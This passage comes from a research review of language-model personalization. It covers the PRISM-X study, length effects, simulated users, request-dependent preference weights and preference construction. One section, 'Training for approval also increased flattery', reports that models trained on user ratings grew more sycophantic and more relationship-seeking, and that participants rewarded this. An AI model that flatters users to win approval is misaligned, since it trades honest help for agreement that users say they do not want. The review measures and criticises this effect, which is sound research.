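Another model's results weaken that conclusion. The model started from shared weights and adjusted them slightly using a reader's survey answers. It also reached 62.4% for known readers, and 63.4% for readers it had never seen. Choosing the best round of training should have had little effect on these figures because the test sets were larger. So the shared logistic regression may have done badly because it fitted its training data too closely, and 90 choices per reader may have brought little advantage over a well-trained shared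 model.

OpenAI's o4-mini language model gave similar results. It predicted 61.4% of a reader's choices from either the survey alone or a written profile based on 90 choices, and combining the two didn't help. Without any examples or survey answers, it predicted the majority's choice about 67.7% of the time. Given how often readers disagreed with the majority, that corresponds to roughly 60% of individual choices, so the personal information seems to have added little.

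Chung and colleagues also described each reader's choices with 13 named concepts, such as suspense, vivid imagery and dialogue. Most readers fell into large groups with mild tastes, but a few had strong ones, including one who had an exceptionally strong preference for dialogue. Readers' survey answers sometimes matched these profiles. For example, all nine members of one group whose choices favored suspense said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thriller novels.

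Groups like these may be easier to identify than a full set of personal weights. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader in several literary datasets and found two broad clusters. General readers mostly fell into one, while literature students were spread across both. Assigning a reader to one of two groups takes far fewer choices from that reader than estimating a dozen weights, but it would miss someone who wants dialogue above everything else.

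## How PRISM participants judged models trained on their own ratings

A person's past ratings may help train a model they like even if those ratings do little to predict their next choice, because training changes the model's answers. *PRISM-X* tested this in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, by having 530 PRISM participants compare four models blind. They clearly preferred the two models trained on PRISM ratings. It made little difference whether that training adapted to each participant or pooled everyone's ratings.

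### Four models and a personal embedding

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The pooled model was the same model after direct preference optimization on all the PRISM ratings. The personal model was trained on the same ratings and also learned an embedding for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training, only instructions that described the participant. Some descriptions gave demographics such as age and employment. Others added the participant's written preferences from 2023 and a profile that GPT-4o had compiled from their old conversations.

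The personal embedding comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. A language model converts each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this Llama model. The method puts ten extra lists in front of the prompt. These "soft tokens" don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts their numbers directly. For participant $u$, they are a weighted mix of ten shared components:

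$$E_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\, V_k.$$

Each component $V_k$ is a block of ten soft tokens. All participants share the ten blocks, which contain 409,600 numbers in total, and each participant has only ten weights of their own. A separate embedding would take 40,960 numbers per participant. Half of the training objective uses the participant's own embedding, and the other half uses a generic embedding that is also used for new users.

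Low-rank reward models also represent each user with a few weights, but each component adds to a score, so the weights set a fixed trade-off. Soft tokens pass through the whole network along with the prompt, so the same ten weights can change answers about gardening and immigration in different ways.

Each participant completed four rounds. Three repeated PRISM's conversation types, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, picked a favorite from four models' answers, and then chatted with all four for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

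### What participants preferred

| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-response choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating, compared with generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, compared with generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

The pooled model's advantage over the generic model was about three-quarters as large as the personal model's, in ratings and in price. When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the personal model beat the pooled one in an estimated 51% of head-to-head comparisons (95% interval, 49% to 53%). Each beat the generic model almost 60% of the time.

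The personal model did slightly better on the other measures. Its 1.46-point lead over the pooled model in ratings has a standard error of 0.68, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly 3 points. Its lead in first-response choices was on the edge of statistical significance, and so was the extra 10 cents a week that participants bid for it. They bid under a procedure in which a bid determines whether a person gets a subscription but not its price, which removes the incentive to bid low. But the researchers did not sell any subscriptions, so the bids are weaker evidence than real purchases.

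The gap in ratings also depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of an answer at least once, most often with the pooled model. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically. When the researchers instead dropped the affected conversations, the personal model's lead shrank to 0.9 points. It was 0.7 when they dropped every round with an error and 0.4 when they dropped every affected participant. The lead in first responses hardly changed when they dropped rounds or participants, so it is better evidence than the ratings for a small benefit from personal training.

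Participants also rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences. The personal model scored 7.0 points higher than the generic model, and the pooled model scored 5.5 points higher even though it had no information about who they were. The prompted model scored 3.9 points lower than the generic model, even though its instructions described them. People seem to feel that a model suits them personally when they like its answers, whatever the reason.

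That is a problem for studies that compare a personalized model only with an unpersonalized one. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalized assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. But the responses were tailored to invented personas rather than to the participants, so the result must reflect qualities that many people like. The pooled model in *PRISM-X*, which was not personalized, won 58% of its comparisons with the generic model.

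### How much of the preference was for longer answers

All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but their first responses averaged 355 characters for the personal and pooled models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a response. At that rate, the 49 characters that training added to the personal and pooled models' responses would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which accounts for much of both models' advantage.

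The researchers repeated their comparisons with length held constant:

| Advantage over the generic model | Personal | Personal, adjusted for length | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favorite first response | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating points | 5.78 | 3.26 | 4.33 | 2.54 |

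*PRISM-X* treats the personal model's remaining advantage as a sign that the embeddings captured individual preferences beyond length. The comparison with the pooled model is weaker evidence for this. After the length adjustment, the personal model leads by only 0.72 rating points and no longer leads in the rankings. Its lead in first responses is unchanged, because the two models' first responses were about equally long.

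Adjusting for answer length can also hide some of a personal model's success. PRISM participants disagreed more about length than about any other feature Chen and colleagues measured, so a good personal model should write shorter answers for some people and longer ones for others. Conversation length is an even worse control, since people may keep talking to a model because they like it.

Length explains most of the prompted model's poor results. With length held constant, participants chose its responses and ranked it first about as often as they did for the generic model, though they still rated it 2 points lower. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversation, found a similar pattern with newer assistants. Responses written with a user profile won only 45.2% of comparisons, and the assistants that shortened their answers most when given a profile did worst. Describing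 the user in a prompt may therefore work better than either result suggests, provided the model doesn't also become terse.

### What a small personal gain can mean

Participants preferred the model trained on pooled ratings from people in dozens of countries over the generic model in every type of conversation. The simplest explanation is that most participants like similar things, since pooling very different preferences could have produced a compromise that suited nobody. This fits the finding that personal weights add little to predictions of users' choices.

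But a mean gain of 1.46 points could hide large differences between participants. For example, one in ten might have gained about 15 points and the rest nothing. A company might reasonably offer personalization for that minority.

The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly. People who ask about similar things may like similar answers, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn, for example, to answer religious questions the way people who ask them tend to prefer. If the returning participants brought up the same subjects in the same style as in 2023, their messages already contained some of the information the personal embedding was supposed to add.

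Most participants had only about six conversations, so there was little data for training the embeddings. Ratings of PRISM's short answers can teach a model to be more informative and avoid needless refusals, which nearly everyone wants, but the ratings may include few examples of the styles and values people disagree about.

The base model might be too small to turn an embedding into a noticeably different style. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested the personal method on only one base model. It tested prompting at two sizes, and participants rated the 70-billion-parameter model 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. A bigger model therefore wouldn't necessarily have increased the gain from the personal method.

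Ten weights per person might also be too few. Li and colleagues showed that their general approach can learn opposite tastes. In their test, seven simulated annotators always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced no text, which is the best possible response to that preference. But this version gave each annotator a separate embedding instead of a mix of shared components, and the annotators were perfectly consistent. Real participants' tastes are weaker and harder to fit into ten numbers.

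Running the personal model with its generic embedding, and everything else unchanged, would help separate these explanations. If participants liked the resulting answers just as much, the small lead over the pooled model would come from some other effect of the training method, not from a match with their tastes. If they liked them less, the personal embeddings would be helping, and collecting more data per person would be worthwhile.

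### Written preferences two years later

Participants' written statements suggest that their preferences did not change much between the two studies. A large change would have made their old ratings a poor guide. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues had asked them to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. When participants saw their statements again in 2025, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

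The 92% probably overstates the stability, because it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself, especially if it says that a model should be honest, polite and unbiased. When the researchers invited people to edit their statements to match their current views, 47% made changes. Some only fixed the wording, while others relaxed a rule or added conditions for particular situations. The edits were mostly small, averaging about 121 characters among those who made any. A stricter test would have asked people to write a new statement before seeing the old one.

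The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to extract pairs of opposites from the statements, such as warm and robotic, and grouped them into six dimensions:

- brevity or expansiveness
- factual honesty
- civility
- neutrality or partisanship
- content restrictions
- human warmth

Brevity and content restrictions on the list resemble the usual preference axes of verbosity and harmlessness, but common steerable systems have no axis for neutrality or warmth. The researchers set the number of groups at six, so the result doesn't show that six axes would be enough. Several of the dimensions may not need a separate weight for each user, since hardly anyone asks for a model that is rude or makes things up.

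People can keep stating the same preferences while the weight they give each one changes. Someone can also want "concise but complete" answers for years without telling a developer how many words that means. The prompted model had many participants' statements in its instructions and still did worse than the generic model, partly because its answers were short. Participants nevertheless liked the idea of being asked, rating the acceptability of personalization based on their written instructions at about 76 out of 100, compared with 61 for demographics and 36 for tracking their facial expressions or eye movements.

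### Why simulated users are a poor test of personalization

Before *PRISM-X*, the evidence for this method on PRISM came from a test by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4o played the participants. A personal model with ten components won or tied 62% of its comparisons with a pooled model when both also received text about the user. A version of the personal model without that text is closer to the one that real participants tried. It won or tied 51% of comparisons for one sample of 20 users and 65% for another of 70. Because these figures include ties, even 51% need not mean an advantage.

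*PRISM-X* tested how well GPT-4o could stand in for its participants. GPT-4o was given each person's demographics, self-description and written preferences. In one version it ranked the four models after reading the person's actual conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own. As a benchmark, the study measured how consistent participants were with themselves by comparing each person's ranking with the order implied by their ratings in the same round. The last column below converts the study's rank correlations into the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

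| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favorite | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The human benchmark is generous, since people gave the two judgments within minutes of each other, but GPT-4o still fell far short of it. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it did only slightly better than guessing, and it often picked a model because of its position in the list. It ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7%. Real participants only slightly preferred the model listed last.

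GPT-4o did much better on averages. Its overall scores for the four models closely matched the human ones, and both versions put the two trained models on top. But ranking four models that differ this much requires knowing only what most people like. A test of personalization has to judge whether an answer suits one person better than another, which is harder. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personal one, the reverse of the human result.

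When simulating users, GPT-4o also tended to start conversations about remote work or universal basic income, while real people asked about abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. If people disagree most about the subjects missing from the simulated conversations, the simulation leaves out the cases where personalization might matter most.

Another risk is that an AI judge rewards answers for looking personalized. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people compare ordinary answers with ones tailored to facts about a real user. The human judges found 54.6% of the tailored answers no better than the ordinary ones, while every AI judge gave higher scores on average. Several AI judges favored answers that mentioned a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the human judges. The human judges were not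 the users, so they could have missed some benefits.

Large gains with simulated users, like those Shenfeld and colleagues reported on PRISM, are therefore weak evidence about real people. GPT-4o is old, and newer simulators may be better. Before relying on one, researchers should check that it predicts which answers a particular person prefers, not just which model wins overall.

### Training for approval also increased flattery

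Real people's approval is also an imperfect measure of what they want. *PRISM-X* used GPT-5.4 to grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy, which means excessive agreement and unwarranted praise. The pooled and personal models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

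Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even with length and the other traits held constant. A one-point increase in specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much training changed each trait suggests that greater specificity accounted for about 2.2 rating points and greater sycophancy for about 1.1. The sycophancy figure is about three-quarters the size of the 1.46-point gap between personal and pooled training. These are correlations, and some of what GPT-5.4 counted as flattery may have been welcome support in a conversation about someone's feelings.

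A user can enjoy agreement during a short chat and still want a model that points out their mistakes. Many participants asked for honest and unbiased answers in their written statements, yet on average they gave flattering answers higher ratings. A developer who fitted preference weights to such ratings could predict approval accurately and still produce a model that those users would reject after relying on it for a month.

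Longer studies could detect such effects, but they need a comparison group that uses an unpersonalized model for just as long. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice on five consecutive days. Some used an unpersonalized model, and others used one that drew on past conversations or a survey. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization.

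## Trade-offs that change with the request

Personal weights may predict so little because a person weighs the same qualities differently on different requests. A single set of weights would then be only an average and might suit few of the requests. PRISM gives some reason to suspect this, since participants' weights on most features varied at least as much across their own conversations as between people.

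### When separate scores can be added together

Economists and decision analysts worked out decades ago when a sum of separate scores can represent someone's preferences. The main condition is preferential independence. A group of attributes meets it if the person's preferences over that group don't depend on the values the options share on the other attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to decisions with several criteria, *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describes a consultant choosing an office who would pay $250 more a month for 250 extra square feet. Size and cost are preferentially independent of commuting time only if the consultant would make the same trade whether the office was around the corner or an hour away.

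Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Suppose a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three attributes matter to them. If every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, there are value functions $v_k$ such that the person ranks options by

$$V(a) = \sum_k v_k(a_k),$$

and if any group fails the condition, no such sum exists. With only two attributes, the theorem needs a further condition. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* later made preferential independence a standard check in decision analysis.

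A weighted sum of axis scores is stricter than this, because each $v_k$ has to be a straight line. In another example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, someone prefers three pairs of pants and no jackets to three jackets and no pants, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce both preferences, because if three pairs of pants are worth more than three jackets, six pairs must be worth more than three of each. Curved values can produce both. For example, if three pairs of pants are worth 2, six pairs 2.5 and three jackets 1, the totals are 2 against 1 in the first choice and 3 against 2.5 in the second. So when a weighted sum fails, curving the scores may fix it without changing the person's weights from one request to another.

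Curved scores don't help when preferential independence fails. Many diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so a wine has no fixed value that can be added to the value of the main course. With a chatbot, the request is like the main course. The user has already chosen the request and compares only the responses, but which response is better can still depend on the request.

### Caveats in a medical answer and in a recipe

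Suppose a user wants caveats when asking whether two medicines are safe together, and none when asking for a pancake recipe. The model has two axes, directness and caution, and these are the scores:

| Request | Response | Directness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Plain answer | 8 | 2 |
| Medicines | Answer with caveats | 6 | 7 |
| Pancakes | Plain recipe | 9 | 1 |
| Pancakes | Recipe with caveats | 7 | 6 |

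For both requests, adding caveats lowers directness by 2 points and raises caution by 5. With weight $t$ on caution and $1-t$ on directness, the version with caveats leads by $5t - 2(1-t) = 7t - 2$, so it wins for both requests when $t$ is above 2/7 and for neither when $t$ is below 2/7. No value of $t$ favors a warning about drug interactions without also favoring warnings about hot pans. Allowing negative weights doesn't change this, and neither does adding axes on which caveats change the score by the same amount for both requests.

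The fixed weight that best predicts this user's choices could also serve them badly. If nine in ten of their requests are for recipes and the rest are medical questions, a low weight on caution predicts 90% of their choices correctly, but a model using that weight leaves the caveats out of every medical answer.

Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many decision analysts blame failures of independence on badly chosen attributes. In this example, a developer could replace caution with "warnings this reader needs". The caveats would still add 5 points to the medical answer but none to the recipe, so any $t$ between 2/7 and 1 would fit both choices. This is a good reply, but it makes scoring harder, because the scorer must judge from the request which warnings are necessary, and a nurse and a first-time patient may need different ones.

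### Fixed axes whose importance varies

A more general reply keeps the axes and lets their importance depend on the situation. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations*, prove when preferences have the form

$$V(a,b,z) = f(a,z) + g(b,z) + h(z),$$

which is a sum only once the context $z$ is held fixed. One special case gives each good a weight that depends on $z$. Their example of a context is what the neighbors own, which can change how much a person cares about each kind of good. For a chatbot, $z$ would be the request, and $h(z)$ would cancel whenever someone compares two responses to it. The theorem shows that such preferences can be perfectly coherent, though it provides no evidence that chatbot users have them.

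In the MIT study *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) turn the idea into a learning method for robots. A robot arm can pass directly over a stove that is off, but should keep some distance as the stove heats up and more when it is very hot. A conventional system would learn a new reward for each temperature. In the researchers' account, the person always values safety over efficiency, and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety.

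Their method learns these two parts separately. For each feature, such as distance from a laptop, the person sees two situations and says in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. A full mug beside the laptop is worse than an empty one in the same place. With the stove off, every distance from it is equally acceptable. A small neural network uses these answers to turn the raw feature $\phi_k(s)$ in situation $s$ into a calibrated feature $\phi'_k(s)$. Ordinary comparisons then determine one fixed weight for each calibrated feature:

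$$R(s) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \phi'_k(s).$$

With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many of these ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage was up to 15% with only five to ten comparisons. The tenfold saving doesn't count the 100 to 300 questions each method used beforehand. The simulated users' rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. Its lead narrowed when context affected every feature.

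Twelve people then taught the method how far a robot should stay from a person when carrying utensils of varying sharpness, and from a stove at varying heat. Each answered 100 questions per feature. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the raw ones, even after 25 questions. The ratings leveled off after 50. For distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven shared a pattern and the other five each had their own.

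So the effect of context was partly shared and partly personal. But an uncalibrated feature that ignores sharpness is a weak baseline, and participants didn't rate features that other participants had taught, which would have shown how much the personal variations mattered to them. Robot distances are also much easier to measure than qualities such as warmth or tact.

### What happens to a slider

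For language models, request-dependent weights give

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}(x)\, a_k(x,y),$$

where $a_k(x,y)$ is the response's score on axis $k$ and $w_{u,k}(x)$ is how much user $u$ cares about that axis on request $x$. The simplest version splits each weight into a personal part and a shared part:

$$w_{u,k}(x) = \theta_{u,k}\, s_k(x).$$

The shared part $s_k(x)$ is how much axis $k$ usually matters for this kind of request. A developer could learn it from all users' choices, and would still need only one number per axis for each user, $\theta_{u,k}$.

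Suppose caution has a shared importance of 1 for medical questions and 0.1 for recipes, and directness has an importance of 1 for both. If the user's personal weight on directness is 1, medical answers include caveats once the user's personal weight on caution exceeds 0.4, but recipes include them only once it exceeds 4. A caution slider would still work, but turning it up would add caveats to medical answers long before it added any to recipes. A user who set it to 1 would get caveats in medical answers and none in recipes, as the user in the example wanted.

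A doctor whose child has a nut allergy might want caveats in recipes but none in medical answers, which no positive setting of this slider can provide. The shared importance would have to be replaced by personal weights, one for each axis and each kind of request. With five axes and 20 kinds of request, that is 100 numbers per user instead of five. PRISM's data suggested that estimating one person's weight on length with even moderate reliability takes about 65 conversations. If each kind of request needed that many, the total would be 1,300. The doctor could far more easily write "skip the caveats on medical questions, but always flag nuts".

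Letting the weights vary also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a model with new weights for every request could fit almost any choices after the fact. The function $w_u(x)$ has to be simple enough that fitting it on some requests predicts choices on others.

### Inferring the context before judging the response

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues had already made a similar argument for chatbots in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Most choices between responses aren't basic in this sense. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues suggest that such unstated context helps explain why human annotators agree on only about 65%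 of comparisons.

They split a reward model's task into working out the context and judging the responses in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one response is than the other in the true context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it. If the model guesses that the context is $\hat c$, its error satisfies

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

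The first term on the right is the error in the model's estimate for the true context, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context. Suppose caveats are worth 3 points to a patient, and the model estimates 2.5 for patients and −1 for doctors. If it mistakes the patient for a doctor, its error is 4 points, of which 0.5 come from misjudging what patients want and 3.5 from misjudging who is asking.

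The split is useful only if the context is simpler than the answer. Pitis and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the context could just state which response is preferred. Judging would then be trivial, and inferring the context would be as hard as writing the response.

One test of the judging step used more than 20,000 examples, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, in which a change of context reverses the preference between two responses. Without the context, a model can only guess which response is preferred. Existing models made some use of the context but sometimes gave it too little weight. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Specific criteria for a request also helped more than a general user profile, as we would expect if preferences change with the request.

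Researchers later trained models to act on opposite preferences. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that one person may be cautious in one situation and take risks in another. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice dilemmas with conflicting values. Training on only one side of each conflict gave 85% accuracy for that side but lowered accuracy for the other from 64% to 35%. Training on both sides gave 88% and 82%, respectively. A single model can therefore learn to follow either preference. But the researchers told it which to follow each time, and the dilemmas were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer from a request what a real user wants.

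### Do motives change how people judge refusals?

*Let Them Down Easy!* is one of the few experiments with human participants to vary the context of a request. Its 480 American participants read a neutral question along with a motive for asking it, then rated the response. For a question about interesting experiments with household chemicals, the participant took the role of either a science teacher planning a safe lesson or someone trying to create dangerous reactions. Each participant rated eight responses, four for harmless motives and four for harmful ones.

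The manner of the response had a far larger average effect than the motive. But weights can change with context even when the context has no average effect. If caveats raise ratings by 2 points for medical questions and lower them by 2 for recipes, the average rating may still be the same for both. Testing for a change in weights means checking whether the motive changed how much people minded each kind of refusal.

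The table shows how much lower satisfaction was, on a seven-point scale, than for a full answer with the same kind of motive. The figures are calculated from the study's regression.

| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −2.95 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.16 | −2.21 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −3.01 | −2.47 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.56 | −1.25 |

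People minded refusals 0.3 to 1 point less when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. The paper concludes the opposite from its regression coefficients, but those coefficients have no unique values. This is because the regression includes a term for whether the response suited the motive, which the motive and the type of response together already determine. The table uses the group averages that the coefficients add up to, which do have unique values.

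The order of the responses hardly changed, with only explanations and redirections switching ranks. In this study, context changed how much people cared about the manner of a refusal, but one fixed ranking would have served them almost as well as one that varied with context. Real motives might matter more than assigned ones, because the participants were playing roles and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took them.

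### Most facts about a user don't matter for a given request

Zhang and colleagues provide less direct evidence in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. A language model extracted attributes of 47 real users from their chat histories, such as "Java developer" or "prefers bullet points". Three annotators then judged 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a new prompt, marking the attribute as relevant if it should change the response in any way.

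Each human annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while language models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a request for a basic definition, because the answer could mention creative processes. After training on the human judgments, it marked creativity as irrelevant to the answer.

The 20% would probably be lower for random requests, since the researchers removed combinations of users and prompts that seemed to have fewer than two relevant attributes. The annotators agreed only moderately, and they were judging on behalf of strangers.

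This supports giving most facts about a person zero weight on most requests. It is weaker evidence that the weights on preference axes change from request to request, because many of the attributes are biographical. Being a Java developer is irrelevant to a pancake recipe, but a preference for short answers might apply to both coding questions and recipes. Treating every stored fact as relevant could make a personalized model worse even if the user's tastes never changed.

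### Preferences that people form while choosing

A more radical objection is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that support this view.

The best-known evidence comes from gambles, including some that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered in a Las Vegas casino. One bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the one with the large prize, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

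This pattern is too consistent to be explained by careless answers. Slovic attributes it to people giving more weight to an attribute when it has the same units as the answer. A price is in money, so the size of a cash prize counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. In a related experiment, replacing cash with prizes such as dinners and movie passes reduced these reversals from 41% to 24%.

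If preference reversals also occur with chatbots, a person's weights would depend on how a developer measures them. Someone may give more weight to accuracy when rating a response from 1 to 100 and more to tone when picking a favorite, and neither set of weights would be the true one. But experience can make preferences more stable. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Chatbot users get plenty of repetition but rarely such clear feedback.

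Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision. The shifts disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Weights fitted to choices could therefore reflect temporary shifts that are gone by the next request.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Request-dependent weights, inconsistency and preferences formed while choosing can all make fixed weights fail, but they predict different results when researchers repeat a comparison. Suppose one person judges many pairs in which the only difference is an added caveat. The percentages below are **invented** and show how often the person would favor the version with caveats:

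| Explanation | Medical questions, choosing | Same pairs a week later | Recipes, choosing | Medical questions, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste for caveats | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Weights that depend on the request | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Inconsistency | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Preference that depends on the method | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

In the inconsistency row, the person would also often reverse their answer to the same pair. A preference that formed during the decision and then faded would appear as a change from the first column to the second. Researchers could detect it most easily by also asking about caveats before the choice and again some minutes afterward.

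The caveats have to be equivalent in both kinds of request. If the medical caveats are more informative than the recipe ones, a person who values information and has fixed weights could produce the same pattern as someone whose weights change. This is partly why the reversals between feedback datasets are hard to interpret.

Context that the user doesn't mention is harder to detect. A person who asks the same medical question twice may be worried about a symptom the first time and writing a novel the second. If they prefer a different answer each time, they will seem inconsistent unless researchers ask what each answer was for. If the stated purpose predicts how preferences change on new questions, a model could learn from it. PRISM can't show how much of the variation between conversations comes from unstated context, because few participants rated the same responses twice and none had to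 say what they needed each answer for.
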